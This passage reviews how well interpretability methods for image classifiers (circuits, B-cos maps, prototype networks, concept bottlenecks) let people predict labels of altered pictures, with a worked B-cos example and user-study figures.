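In their circuit studies, Rajaram, Żukowska, Anani, and Andrade and Konkle tested what happens when they change the network, but none of them asked people to predict the label of a changed picture. Circuits with unnamed parts would probably not help people make that prediction.

The scores in a B-cos map add up exactly to the output for one picture, but the weights used to compute them change with the picture, so the scores can mislead about the effect of changing an input. For example, a B-cos neuron with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and an output of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, all of it credited to the first input. The second input gets a score of zero, yet setting it to zero raises the output to 3, because the inputs then line up with the weights.

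HIVE tested prototypes with people, but it measured a different skill, which was judging whether a label was right. Participants who saw a prototype network's reasons for labelling birds did better than those who saw Grad-CAM, accepting 73 per cent of the correct labels but also 54 per cent of the wrong ones.

Concept bottlenecks come closest to letting people predict how a changed picture will be labelled, because anyone with the concept scores and the last layer's weights can calculate the label by hand. They also made fewer errors than an ordinary network when Koh and colleagues moved birds to backgrounds that had not been paired with their species in training. The bottleneck models mislabelled about 48 to 50 per cent of these pictures, compared with about 63 per cent for the ordinary network.

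But a person who wants to predict the label of an altered picture must first predict its concept scores. In 2025, Jessica Bader and colleagues tested this step with 38,400 synthetic pictures of birds, each with one attribute replaced, such as the colour of the wings. The concept models they tested often failed to recognise the new attribute. Someone who expected the wing-colour score to match the picture would have calculated the last step, from scores to label, correctly and still predicted the wrong label, because the network that turns pixels into concept scores is as hard to understand as any other.
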